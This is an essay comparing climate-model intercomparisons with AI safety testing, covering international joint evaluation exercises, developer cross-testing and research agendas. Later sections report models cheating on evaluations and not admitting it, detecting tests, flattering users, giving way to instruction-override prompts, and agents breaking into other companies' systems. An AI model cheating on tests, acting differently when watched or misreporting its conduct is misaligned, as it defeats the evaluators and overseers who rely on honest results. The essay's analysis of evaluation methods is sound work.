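AIMIP expected entrants to publish their models' weights and explain in detail how they had trained and selected the models. The journal was stricter. In June its executive editor, Juan Antonio Añel, objected in the online discussion of *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) that some of the code and data were not in permanent public archives, and said the paper could not be published until they were. He rejected a first attempt to fix this and accepted a second in late July. By then the training code for every entry, including Google's and NVIDIA's, was in a public archive.

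The AI models reproduced the average climate well. Most had smaller errors than the one conventional model that Henn and colleagues used for comparison, and Henn (2026) says in *Introducing AIMIP* that the best halved the error in quantities such as near-surface air temperature. The AI models also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño. They tended to make day-to-day weather too calm, typically by 2 to 10 per cent.

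The models were less reliable on climate change. Google's models, the University of Washington's and the two from ArchesWeather captured the extra warming of 2015 to 2024 reasonably well, while those from Ai2, NVIDIA and Maryland captured much less of it. An earlier version of Ai2's model, which received carbon dioxide data, had followed the warming trend, so Henn and colleagues think the ban on this input explains the failure.

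The models' results differed most when the organisers made the whole ocean 2 or 4 degrees warmer. In physical models, the air over the sea warms by about the same amount and the air over land warms more. Google's higher-resolution model and the University of Washington's came fairly close to this. The ArchesWeather models did not reproduce the extra warming over land, and the models from Ai2, NVIDIA and Maryland implausibly made the land colder. Ai2 led the project and still published this poor result for its own model, which speaks well of AIMIP.

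The first of the journal's two anonymous referees asked for major revisions. *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”* (2026) objects that the project has several purposes but no single scientific question. The entries differed in architecture, training method, time step and much else, so if one model beats another, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. The groups also applied the warmer ocean in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement in that test.

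The referee also found that the University of Washington had not followed the rules. It submitted an existing model whose training data ran to June 2016, overlapping the ten-year test period by a year and a half. The AI models also had an advantage over the conventional one, because the organisers scored the models against ERA5, the dataset used to train the AI models. A model could match ERA5 closely, and so have a low error, without getting the physics right. The paper hardly tested extreme weather, although the project's stated goals included it. The second referee, who reported in October, thought the paper could be published as it was and offered only suggestions.

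The first referee's criticisms, which concern what the results mean, are mostly fair, but they don't undermine the more basic finding that companies will enter a shared test, follow most of its rules and let others publish unflattering results. Outsiders have already started to use the data. PCMDI, the Livermore group that hosted CMIP's early archives, shows its own assessment of the models on a web page, *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)*.

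However, the companies risked little. Several of the models, including Google's and NVIDIA's, grew out of systems their developers had already described in papers. Climate models are also far removed from the products that earn either company most of its revenue. AIMIP's organisers hoped to make AI models more visible and credible among climate scientists, which was clearly in the companies' interest too.

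AIMIP used WCRP's methods and data conventions, but WCRP did not run it, and WCRP's rules would have made it difficult to do so. According to WCRP's report of its April 2026 committee meeting, a project must consult the secretariat, send the committee a one-page summary and wait for WMO's due-diligence clearance before it has any dealings with a company. The same applies to charitable foundations and to money that reaches a project through another institution. A WCRP version of AIMIP would therefore have needed clearance for Google and NVIDIA before anyone could discuss the experiment with them.

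WCRP has reasons to be careful, since a company might use its name to promote a product or try to influence its conclusions. But after complaints that the procedure was too burdensome, the secretariat agreed to look into a simpler one, at least for small sums. The committee also promised that its guidance would require steering group members from private firms to be active scientists and declare any conflicts of interest.

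### What an intercomparison needs

Without a shared record of what happened, scientists can only find out that models disagree. Climate science has such a record in its measurements of past weather, but it is imperfect. In Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues' survey, most of the papers that checked models against the past used reconstructions similar to ERA5. These rely partly on a weather model, which may have the same errors as the climate models being checked. The problem is worst for rainfall, where observations are scarce. Modellers also adjust their models to match past observations, so a good match may come from two errors that cancel out.

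The outputs also have to be comparable, and a common file format doesn't guarantee this. In AIMIP, some groups submitted air pressure at the ground and others submitted pressure at sea level. Pressure at the ground varies much more because of mountains, so the errors in the two sets of results were not comparable. The ArchesWeather results did not include rainfall.

Each centre must also use the same version of its model for the whole set of runs, even if it has a better one by the end. If it changed its cloud formulas between the baseline and the quadrupling, it could no longer tell whether carbon dioxide or the new formulas had caused the warming. Henn and colleagues warn that their entries were snapshots of models still in development, so the results may not apply to the next versions.

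Finally, an intercomparison depends on modelling centres volunteering to take part. Before each phase, CMIP's organisers ask them whether they want another one, and Durack and colleagues say that CMIP would end if the centres decided it wasn't worth the effort. Voluntary entry also limits what people can conclude from the results. When one group of CMIP5 models simulated India's summer monsoon under very high emissions, every model showed less than 6 degrees of warming by the end of the century. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues caution against concluding that real warming will stay below that. Nobody chose those models to cover the full range of possibilities, and many of them share code and ideas, so they may all be wrong in the same way.

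## Could AI safety tests be run as an intercomparison?

AI researchers can copy the basic idea of CMIP fairly easily, by giving several models the same test under the same conditions. Government institutes tried parts of this in three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, and they mostly learned how hard it is to keep the conditions the same.

### Comparing laboratories and comparing models

Several laboratories can check a test method by running it on the same model. If their scores differ, the difference must come from chance or from how they ran the test. Chemists similarly send portions of one water sample to many laboratories to find out which can measure lead reliably.

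Testers can also write one protocol and apply it to many models. If they follow it properly and the results differ too much to be explained by chance, the models themselves differ. CMIP is much closer to this design, because its organisers fix the experiments and the models vary.

In CMIP, each climate centre runs its own model, so an odd result might come from the model or from the way the centre ran it, as in AIMIP's warmer-ocean test. AI testers could avoid this problem because anyone with a paid account can send prompts to a commercial AI model, whereas a big climate model needs a supercomputer and people who know its code. If five institutes each ran the same protocol on the same six AI models, the thirty sets of results would show how much scores vary between institutes and, separately, how much they vary between models.

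The Network hasn't gone that far. It began by comparing laboratories, which made sense because a ranking of models is of little use if competent teams can't agree on one model's score.

### The Network's three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and languages | Harmful requests | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking, all unnamed |
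| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Test items | Three public question sets | 699 prompts, before translation | About 1,500 tasks, plus two public sets of hacking tasks |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, France and South Korea (leaks and fraud); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Who graded the answers | Software | An AI model and people | AI models and people, for leaks and fraud |

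Canada and Kenya also took part in both exercises in 2025, mainly by translating material and checking results. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not on the published participant lists for the other two.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, chose an open-weight Meta model for its trial run. The institutes used school maths problems to find out whether three teams would get the same result, though they knew the problems were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

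At first, Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9 per cent on the maths problems, the UK's at 94.8 and the American one at 96.4. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the code that picked out the final answer from the model's working. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

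On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, and their scores for the same model differed by more than nine points. The British team scored it at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore's at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time tailoring its instructions to the test.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the February 2025 exercise, which moved on to safety. Testers used prompts meant to get two open-weight models to reveal passwords, breach people's privacy, plagiarise or help with crimes. Institutes translated or checked the prompts in nine languages besides English, and people who knew each language reviewed the models' answers.

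The reviewers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both models were usually a little safer in English. They were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts.

An AI model also graded the answers, and its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. It most often wrongly passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, when a prompt asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named man's hair, the model being tested advised legal caution but also explained what kind of hair was needed. The AI grader passed this answer and the human reviewer failed it. Errors like this tend to go in one direction, so they don't cancel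 out over many answers, and using an AI grader alone would probably make the models look safer than they are.

The human reviewers weren't a perfect standard either. Most languages had only a few of them, and some changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had already expired under Canadian law, so a prompt meant to get the model to copy *The Waste Land* didn't test anything there. Climate modellers don't have quite this problem, because a degree of warming is the same in every country.

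The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and act with software tools as well as answering questions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the pass rate for leaks and fraud at about 40 per cent in English. The best rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. Pass rates in the previous exercise reached about 99 per cent, but the models, topics and amount of data were different, so the drop suggests, but does not establish, that agents are harder to make safe. The two AI graders disagreed with people about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and in most languages they were more lenient than people were.

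For the hacking tasks, the institutes agreed on common settings, then changed them one at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the agents' choices more random reduced one agent's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A cleverer agent could have worked around them, but some of those failures probably had more to do with the faults than with the agents' abilities.

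Method mattered about as much as the choice of model in these exercises. Changing the prompt moved one model's reading score by over nine points, while the two models in the language exercise differed by about eleven. The comparison is rough because the tests were different and the American team was trying to get a high score. The hacking results are more encouraging, since several changes to the test settings made little difference. A protocol may need to control only a few settings strictly, but testers have to find out which ones.

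None of this amounts to a CMIP for AI safety. Vij and colleagues named their two models but didn't say which got which score, and the agent exercise didn't name its models. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Only the agent exercise included proprietary models. UK AISI's report of the Network's July 2026 meeting doesn't mention a fourth exercise.

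### When a gap in scores means something

Suppose a laboratory sends a model 300 harmful requests and gets a dangerous answer to 60 of them, a failure rate of 20 per cent. These requests are a sample of all the harmful things people might ask, and another 300 would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this luck of the draw, is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

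The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, on each side of the estimate, so the model's true failure rate is probably between 15.5 and 24.5 per cent.

If another laboratory draws its own 300 requests, its result is just as uncertain. The margin for the difference between the two results is 4.5 times the square root of two, or about 6.4 points. Chance alone could therefore explain results of 20 and 25 per cent, but it is unlikely to fully explain results of 20 and 32 per cent.

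The laboratories may still have tested the same model in different ways. One might state in its prompts that the user is a licensed security tester, which could make the model more willing to help. Another might let the model search the web, where it could find instructions it would not have produced alone.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If every request has a 20 per cent chance of getting a dangerous answer on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer over five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. But if the same 60 of the 300 requests always get a dangerous answer and the other 240 never do, the rate after five attempts is still 20 per cent. Laboratories that count attempts differently could report almost any figure between the two.

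The grader can also create a gap. An AI grader that misses a quarter of the 60 dangerous answers will find only 45, giving a failure rate of 15 per cent.

The protocol therefore has to fix the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the grader before a 12-point gap can be attributed to the models. It should also give every model the same 300 requests, so that no model gets an easier set and smaller differences between them are easier to detect.

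However, using identical prompts isn't always fair. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the Network's July 2026 guidance for independent testers, advises them always to grade answers in the same way but to choose prompts according to what they want to find out. Testers need identical prompts to see whether two models respond differently to the same message. But if they want to know the most each model can do, a shared prompt may suit one model and handicap the other. CMIP makes a similar choice, fixing the carbon dioxide but letting each centre use its own formulas for clouds.

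Testers who adjust their prompts also need to set some questions aside for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a test to make adjustments and reporting results only on the rest. With 300 questions, that would leave 60 to 90 for the final score, and the margin of error would grow to between 8 and 10 points either way.

This is a good argument for pooling. If nine institutes each supplied 300 final test items of similar quality, they would test every model on 2,700 items, and the margin of error would shrink to about 1.5 points without any institute writing more questions than before.

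### What the testers agree on

Network members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on the basics. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they thought testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the transcripts for mistakes, and report how uncertain the results are. They also wanted tests in more languages and headline findings that non-specialists could understand.

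They left some harder questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, how to test a whole system, such as an agent and its tools, instead of the model alone, and how much to publish about dangerous abilities. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report should be, which matters for an intercomparison because CMIP depends on its common format.

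UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the answers that three institutes had published by the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. Singapore's institute explained how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous biological and hacking material. France's recommended running cheap tests first and more expensive ones only if the results could change a decision. The Network had not adopted any of these proposals as rules.

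The Network also launched its guidance for independent testers at the Seoul meeting, and much of it would be useful in an intercomparison. Testers should record the exact version of the model, the company serving it, the prompts and every relevant setting, and keep full logs. These details matter partly because the same open-weight model can give noticeably different results when served by different companies, for instance if one uses a compressed copy.

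But the guidance mainly covers measuring what models can do, using existing tests that software or an AI model can grade. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of what a model tends to do. The Network's first written standard therefore leaves out the main subjects of the language exercise, which measured safeguards, and of the last exercise, which tested agents. So far, the Network's members have agreed most about capability tests, which are the least specific to safety. The Network plans further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

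There is some evidence that companies have noticed this work. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers, cited the language exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), including the especially large disagreements between AI and human graders in Japanese and Telugu. The citation is a good start, but it isn't steering in the strict sense. It would be more convincing if a developer hired Japanese-speaking reviewers because of the results.

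### When developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. AiNews' *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that the companies had special access to versions with fewer safeguards, so the results may not match what ordinary users experienced.

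Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models. *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, from the Ukrainian site Mezha, reports that the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 caused more concern and that most of the models except o3 flattered users to some extent. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted and often refused to answer when they might be wrong.

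The exercise was useful, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's findings had taught it about limitations in its own models. It also took some goodwill, because earlier that August Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms. But it wasn't an intercomparison, because each company chose its own tests. If OpenAI finds a fault in Anthropic's models that Anthropic doesn't look for in OpenAI's, the results don't show whether OpenAI's models have it too.

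A more formal second round nearly happened. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described talks on a new agreement. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* recounts that report in more detail. Early in 2026, the companies and their lawyers worked on a binding contract that would let each company test the other's commercially available models without keeping the other's data.

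Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes ongoing negotiations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a summary by the AI Daily Brief, says the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. A source familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Both companies declined to comment.

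Ehsan suggests several possible obstacles. A company that receives a written warning from a rival and releases its model anyway creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Testing could also reveal trade secrets, or a rival could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. These last two worries seem weaker here, because the contract covered models that customers could already use and barred the companies from keeping data. But a careful list of a model's faults would still be valuable to a competitor. SBS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also worried that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law. Any of these obstacles could have stopped the deal, but nobody outside the companies seems to know whether it has stopped or why.

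A neutral programme could remove some of these difficulties. Developers wouldn't have to let a rival choose the tests or see the raw results, and every entrant would receive its warnings in the same way. The programme couldn't remove the legal risk for a company that gets a bad result and releases the model anyway. A developer could avoid that risk by staying out, which is a problem for a voluntary programme.

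Independent testers don't always need developers to cooperate. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, gave the same 25 scenarios to models from many developers and recorded how often they cheated to score well. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's test is much closer to CMIP than anything the Network has published, because it compares named models under one protocol.

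Luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 62 points. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, such as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1 per cent. A rate of 0.8 per cent is less than one scenario in 25, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in those 25 scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in others.

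The results also can't show why the rates differ, and climate modellers want an explanation as well as a ranking. AI testers could adapt CMIP's clear-sky comparison by running each model with and without its outer safeguards. If two models fail equally often without the safeguards but at very different rates with them, the safeguards probably explain the difference. If the difference comes from training, outsiders will rarely be able to trace it without the training data.

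### Where the comparison with climate science breaks down

Climate modellers can check their simulations against past weather, but there is no similar record of the worst harms from AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control of AI systems, says it is difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside the tested settings. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic raised a related concern in November 2026, arguing that tests using single prompts may miss problems that appear as a conversation develops.

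Even a perfect score would leave a lot of uncertainty about rare failures. If a model passes all 300 items, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the model receives a million similar requests a day, that could mean 10,000 daily failures. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 passes in a row on items that resemble real requests.

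Common faults, such as flattery, do leave a record in ordinary use, so companies could compare how often these faults appear in tests and in real conversations to find out which tests predict well. Serious incidents also provide evidence, and Kumari describes OpenAI testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents. Predicting common faults doesn't prove that a test can predict a catastrophe, but failing to predict them would be a good reason to distrust it.

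An AI model that detects a safety test might behave better in it than in real life, a problem CMIP doesn't have with climate models. Quartz reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to an automated auditor with "I think you're testing me." Such behaviour would be particularly bad for comparisons, since the model that is best at detecting tests could look the safest.

The Network advises reporting any suspicion a model expresses that it is being tested, and considering how that suspicion affects the results. More realistic tasks should also help. Neither fully solves the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that.

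Some models also break the rules of a test to get a better score. UK AISI found such attempts in all its capability tests, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) notes that every model it tested tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked. If one laboratory blocks these attempts and another doesn't, they will report different scores for the same model.

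Testers have better defences against cheating. They can cut off internet access, remove any files that contain the answers, and search the transcripts for forbidden actions. UK AISI believes its published results contain no undetected cheating, though this is hard to rule out. NIST, the US standards agency, wants testers to develop common practices for finding and preventing cheating, which would be an obvious job for a coordinating programme.

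Leaked questions are another threat, because a model may have seen them in training. Keeping the questions private helps, but testers normally have to send them to the developer's servers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, an independent auditing institute, and OpenMined, which builds privacy software, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or receiving the model's weights. They used special hardware to check which software was running, and Google could hide parts of the code. The method is promising but unfinished, because the testers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

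Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without seeing the exact questions. This is sometimes useful, since a developer that learns its model gives dangerous answers in Telugu ought to fix them. It is a problem when the model improves only on the test. AIMIP's referee caught an entrant that had trained on data from part of the test period, but only because outsiders knew what data the entrant had used.

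Without that information, organisers can write new questions for each round and compare models' results on the new and old ones. If a model fails 5 per cent of the published questions and 20 per cent of equally difficult new ones, its developer has probably trained it too closely on the old test. Writing new questions adds work every year. The organisers also need to show that the new questions are as difficult as the old ones, and testing older models on both sets would help them do so.

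That works only if older models remain available, but AI companies replace and withdraw them, and can change how they serve a model without changing the model's name. With full logs, other researchers can regrade the old answers, but they can't test a withdrawn model on new questions.

Organisers could include the same open-weight model in every round and run it on their own computers. If its failure rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent between two large rounds, they would know that the test had become harder or that someone had run the test differently. They could allow for this when judging the newer models. To recheck a withdrawn proprietary model, they would need its developer to keep a copy and let them use it.

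## Could a committee set priorities for research done inside companies?

A company can take part in an intercomparison just by letting others test its models. Following a committee's priorities would be a bigger commitment, because the company would have to put its own staff to work on problems it might not have chosen. How much this matters depends on what share of AI safety research takes place inside companies.

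### Where the research is done

The field is growing fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at AI research venues and found that the number on safety rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent.

Companies publish fewer papers than universities, but their papers have an outsized influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 company papers on generative AI between 2020 and March 2025, with 119,845 citations, or about 78 each. Companies dominated citations even more in safety and reliability research. This is probably partly because anyone who uses a well-known model is likely to cite the paper that introduced it. OpenAI and Anthropic are widely cited but published very few papers, 64 and 62 respectively after adjusting for shared authorship.

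Estimates of staff numbers are much rougher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on an online forum, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on related work such as policy, up from 100. One reader objected that the post counted Google DeepMind but left out other frontier developers with safety teams, and its author promised to add more of them.

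These figures are hard to reconcile, because most papers have several authors and 600 people could hardly have written 1,282 papers in a year. Either many of the authors must be students and academics who work on safety part-time, or *Whose Safety?* used a broader definition of the field.

In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The UK's government institute has over 100 technical staff, though not all of them do the kind of safety research that companies do.

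Public money is easier to trace because governments announce it. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is building an AI system to monitor and restrain AI agents. Most non-profits work with far less. Sampura Research, for example, had raised US$6.5 million. Two former Google researchers are setting it up to keep people involved in supervising AI.

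No frontier developer seems to publish what it spends on safety. The figure would be hard to define because safety work overlaps with product development. For AI research in general, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US government allocated US$1.5 billion to non-defence academic research, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

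None of these figures include research that companies don't publish. A company can publish a result that makes its model look careful and withhold one that would embarrass the company or help a rival. A committee that relied on published papers might recommend a study that three companies had already done privately. It might also assume that a company was still working on a problem because it had once published a paper on it, when the team had since moved to something else.

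*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies' published research concentrates on problems that arise before release, such as alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and testing. Companies give less attention to problems that appear once people are using the model, such as bias. This is roughly what one would expect if companies study what they need to finish a product. A committee would therefore add most by drawing attention to the problems that product teams leave out, but companies have the least reason to take those up.

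### How WCRP chooses

WCRP sets its priorities by choosing broad scientific objectives in a ten-year strategic plan, then deciding in an implementation plan which groups will pursue them. The current strategy expires in 2028, and the Joint Scientific Committee has started on the next one.

Its chair and vice-chair wrote the first draft. Stan and Naish (2026), in *Beyond the Horizon*, propose eight research priorities for 2029 to 2039, after consulting WCRP's leaders and the wider community:

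- how the parts of the Earth system interact
- the water cycle, including floods and droughts
- AI in climate modelling
- the loss of ice and snow
- sea-level rise
- extreme events
- the carbon cycle
- regional risk and resilience

The list leaves out very little of climate science. Even so, when WCRP discussed it in April 2026, participants worried that it gave too little space to atmospheric science and said that the living parts of the climate system needed more attention. Judging by WCRP's summary of the meeting, nobody asked for a shorter list.

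Stan and Naish know that a list like this doesn't settle much. They write that all the current research is relevant, "but we will have to choose and elevate certain topics". They don't say which topics should get lower priority, and leave that to a task team, which has a year to assess what the present plans have achieved and will report to the committee's next full meeting in 2027. They would also like a community workshop that year to help write the new plan, but the committee has made it conditional on finding outside money or help in kind.

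Stopping activities is harder. Besides its core projects, WCRP has six Lighthouse Activities, which it set up to move quickly on new problems and can close when their work is done. One of them, My Climate Risk, studies climate risk starting from the decisions local communities face. It works mostly online, through a network of regional hubs. When its members discussed its future at their general assembly, they were "quite disappointed at the prospect of sunsetting", partly because some hubs had only just joined.

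They had a reasonable case, because My Climate Risk had brought in social scientists and researchers from the Global South, whom the rest of WCRP has struggled to attract. Participants at the meeting suggested that My Climate Risk write down its lessons for WCRP, and that its work could eventually move to the core project on regional information. The committee's published decisions did not include a closing date.

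Another Lighthouse Activity, Safe Landing Climates, was more open to closing in 2027 if it found no ideas for future work. Members probably resist closure most when they have recently joined and still expect to benefit from the activity. The ocean project, by contrast, had difficulty starting new work without ending existing work.

Closing an activity saves WCRP little money, because volunteers do most of the work, and those volunteers may then leave WCRP altogether. So the committee has good reasons to keep adding priorities and few to remove them, which helps to explain why the 2018 review found its priorities unclear.

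A company manager can end a research project quickly and move everyone to another one. An AI committee would rarely need to persuade a company to stop a project, but it would have trouble getting the company to continue work that no longer helped its products.

### An agenda without money, and one with it

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the nearest thing in AI to a WCRP science plan. It came out of a one-day meeting in Singapore that April, which the organisers timed to coincide with a major machine-learning conference. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including academics from the United States and China and researchers from several frontier developers. A small group of experts drafted the document, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, and revised it after participants commented.

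The participants agreed to be named as contributors to the document, but they didn't sign it as governments sign an agreement. Being named didn't commit their employers to anything or mean that each participant agreed with every line.

The document divides the field into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what an AI system can do and how much harm it could cause. Development covers ways to build systems that are reliable from the start, including how to specify what people want and check that the system does it. Control covers work done after a system is built, such as monitoring it and intervening when it misbehaves.

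This is a sensible way to divide the subject, and getting Chinese and American researchers to agree on it was an achievement. But nearly every safety project fits into one of the three areas, so a research manager could work within them without changing any plans.

There is no clear evidence that the consensus changed anyone's funding. A large new fund for alignment research opened in Britain about three months after the consensus came out, but its organisers had probably begun gathering backers before its publication. No funder seems to have cited the document as its reason for opening a call for proposals.

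The British fund is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its partners include:

- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia
- Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- philanthropic and venture funders, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures

The UK government invited partners to contribute grants, computing power or investment in start-ups, so a company could join without handing over cash. The total has since grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

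The first funding round drew more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed the proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in thirteen of those submitted.

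Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, successful applicants could also get more computing power than universities usually have, and advice from the institute's alignment team.

A group of outside experts, including Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, guides the fund's direction. The researchers propose topics within it. In this respect, the fund works more like a national science agency than like WCRP, whose steering groups write the plans.

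The fund probably steered some of its grantees. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are economists who study incentives and information, and their grant is to apply those ideas to the control of AI. Economists of their standing could work on many other things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will use their grant to test, at a meaningful scale, a more predictable method of training models. Silverstein had already helped develop the method, so the grant may have affected the size of the test more than whether it happens.

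The case is weakest for LawZero, which also received a grant. It had already launched in June 2025 to build the system that the grant supports, and it now has public money worth several times the whole fund. Bengio advises the fund and also founded LawZero, which shows how small the field is. An AI committee would need firm rules to keep members with a conflict of interest out of discussions about a grant.

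An agenda's effect is easier to see when money is attached, because somebody has to decide who gets it. The Singapore document could include everything, but the Alignment Project had to turn down over 700 applications. The project also gave researchers outside the companies resources they needed, including computing power. A WCRP-style body could do some of this without a large budget of its own by persuading several funders to share one call for proposals and one panel of reviewers, roughly as the institute did.

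But such a fund depends on its backers' continued interest. When the institute announced the first grants, it promised that the next round would open in summer 2026. By August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants.

The fund also has little direct effect on research inside the companies. OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for other people's work, and OpenAI's own staff can carry on as before. They may use the results, but the Alignment Project cannot require them to.

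### Why companies might ignore a committee

WCRP's influence depends on scientists who have to apply for grants and can use its plans to support their applications. Companies pay their own researchers, so a researcher at Google DeepMind asks a manager for funding instead. That manager has to consider the next model and what competitors are doing. An international committee's recommendations are unlikely to have much influence on the manager if they conflict with a launch date.

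Some people inside the companies think commercial pressure already outweighs safety. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that some have resigned in protest. They knew far more about their employers' work than an outside committee could, and still didn't get the changes they wanted.

Competition law might also be an obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to limit output or slow innovation is an obvious target. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow the most advanced work and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

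The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the combination could protect established companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint.

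*The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary on antitrust law, explains how safety standards could hold back smaller companies without anyone intending it. If the largest developers help decide what counts as a safe model, they also influence when a smaller rival can release one. Research priorities could have the same effect. A committee made up mostly of people from large developers might favour tests that cost millions of dollars to run, and then treat companies that can't afford them as careless.

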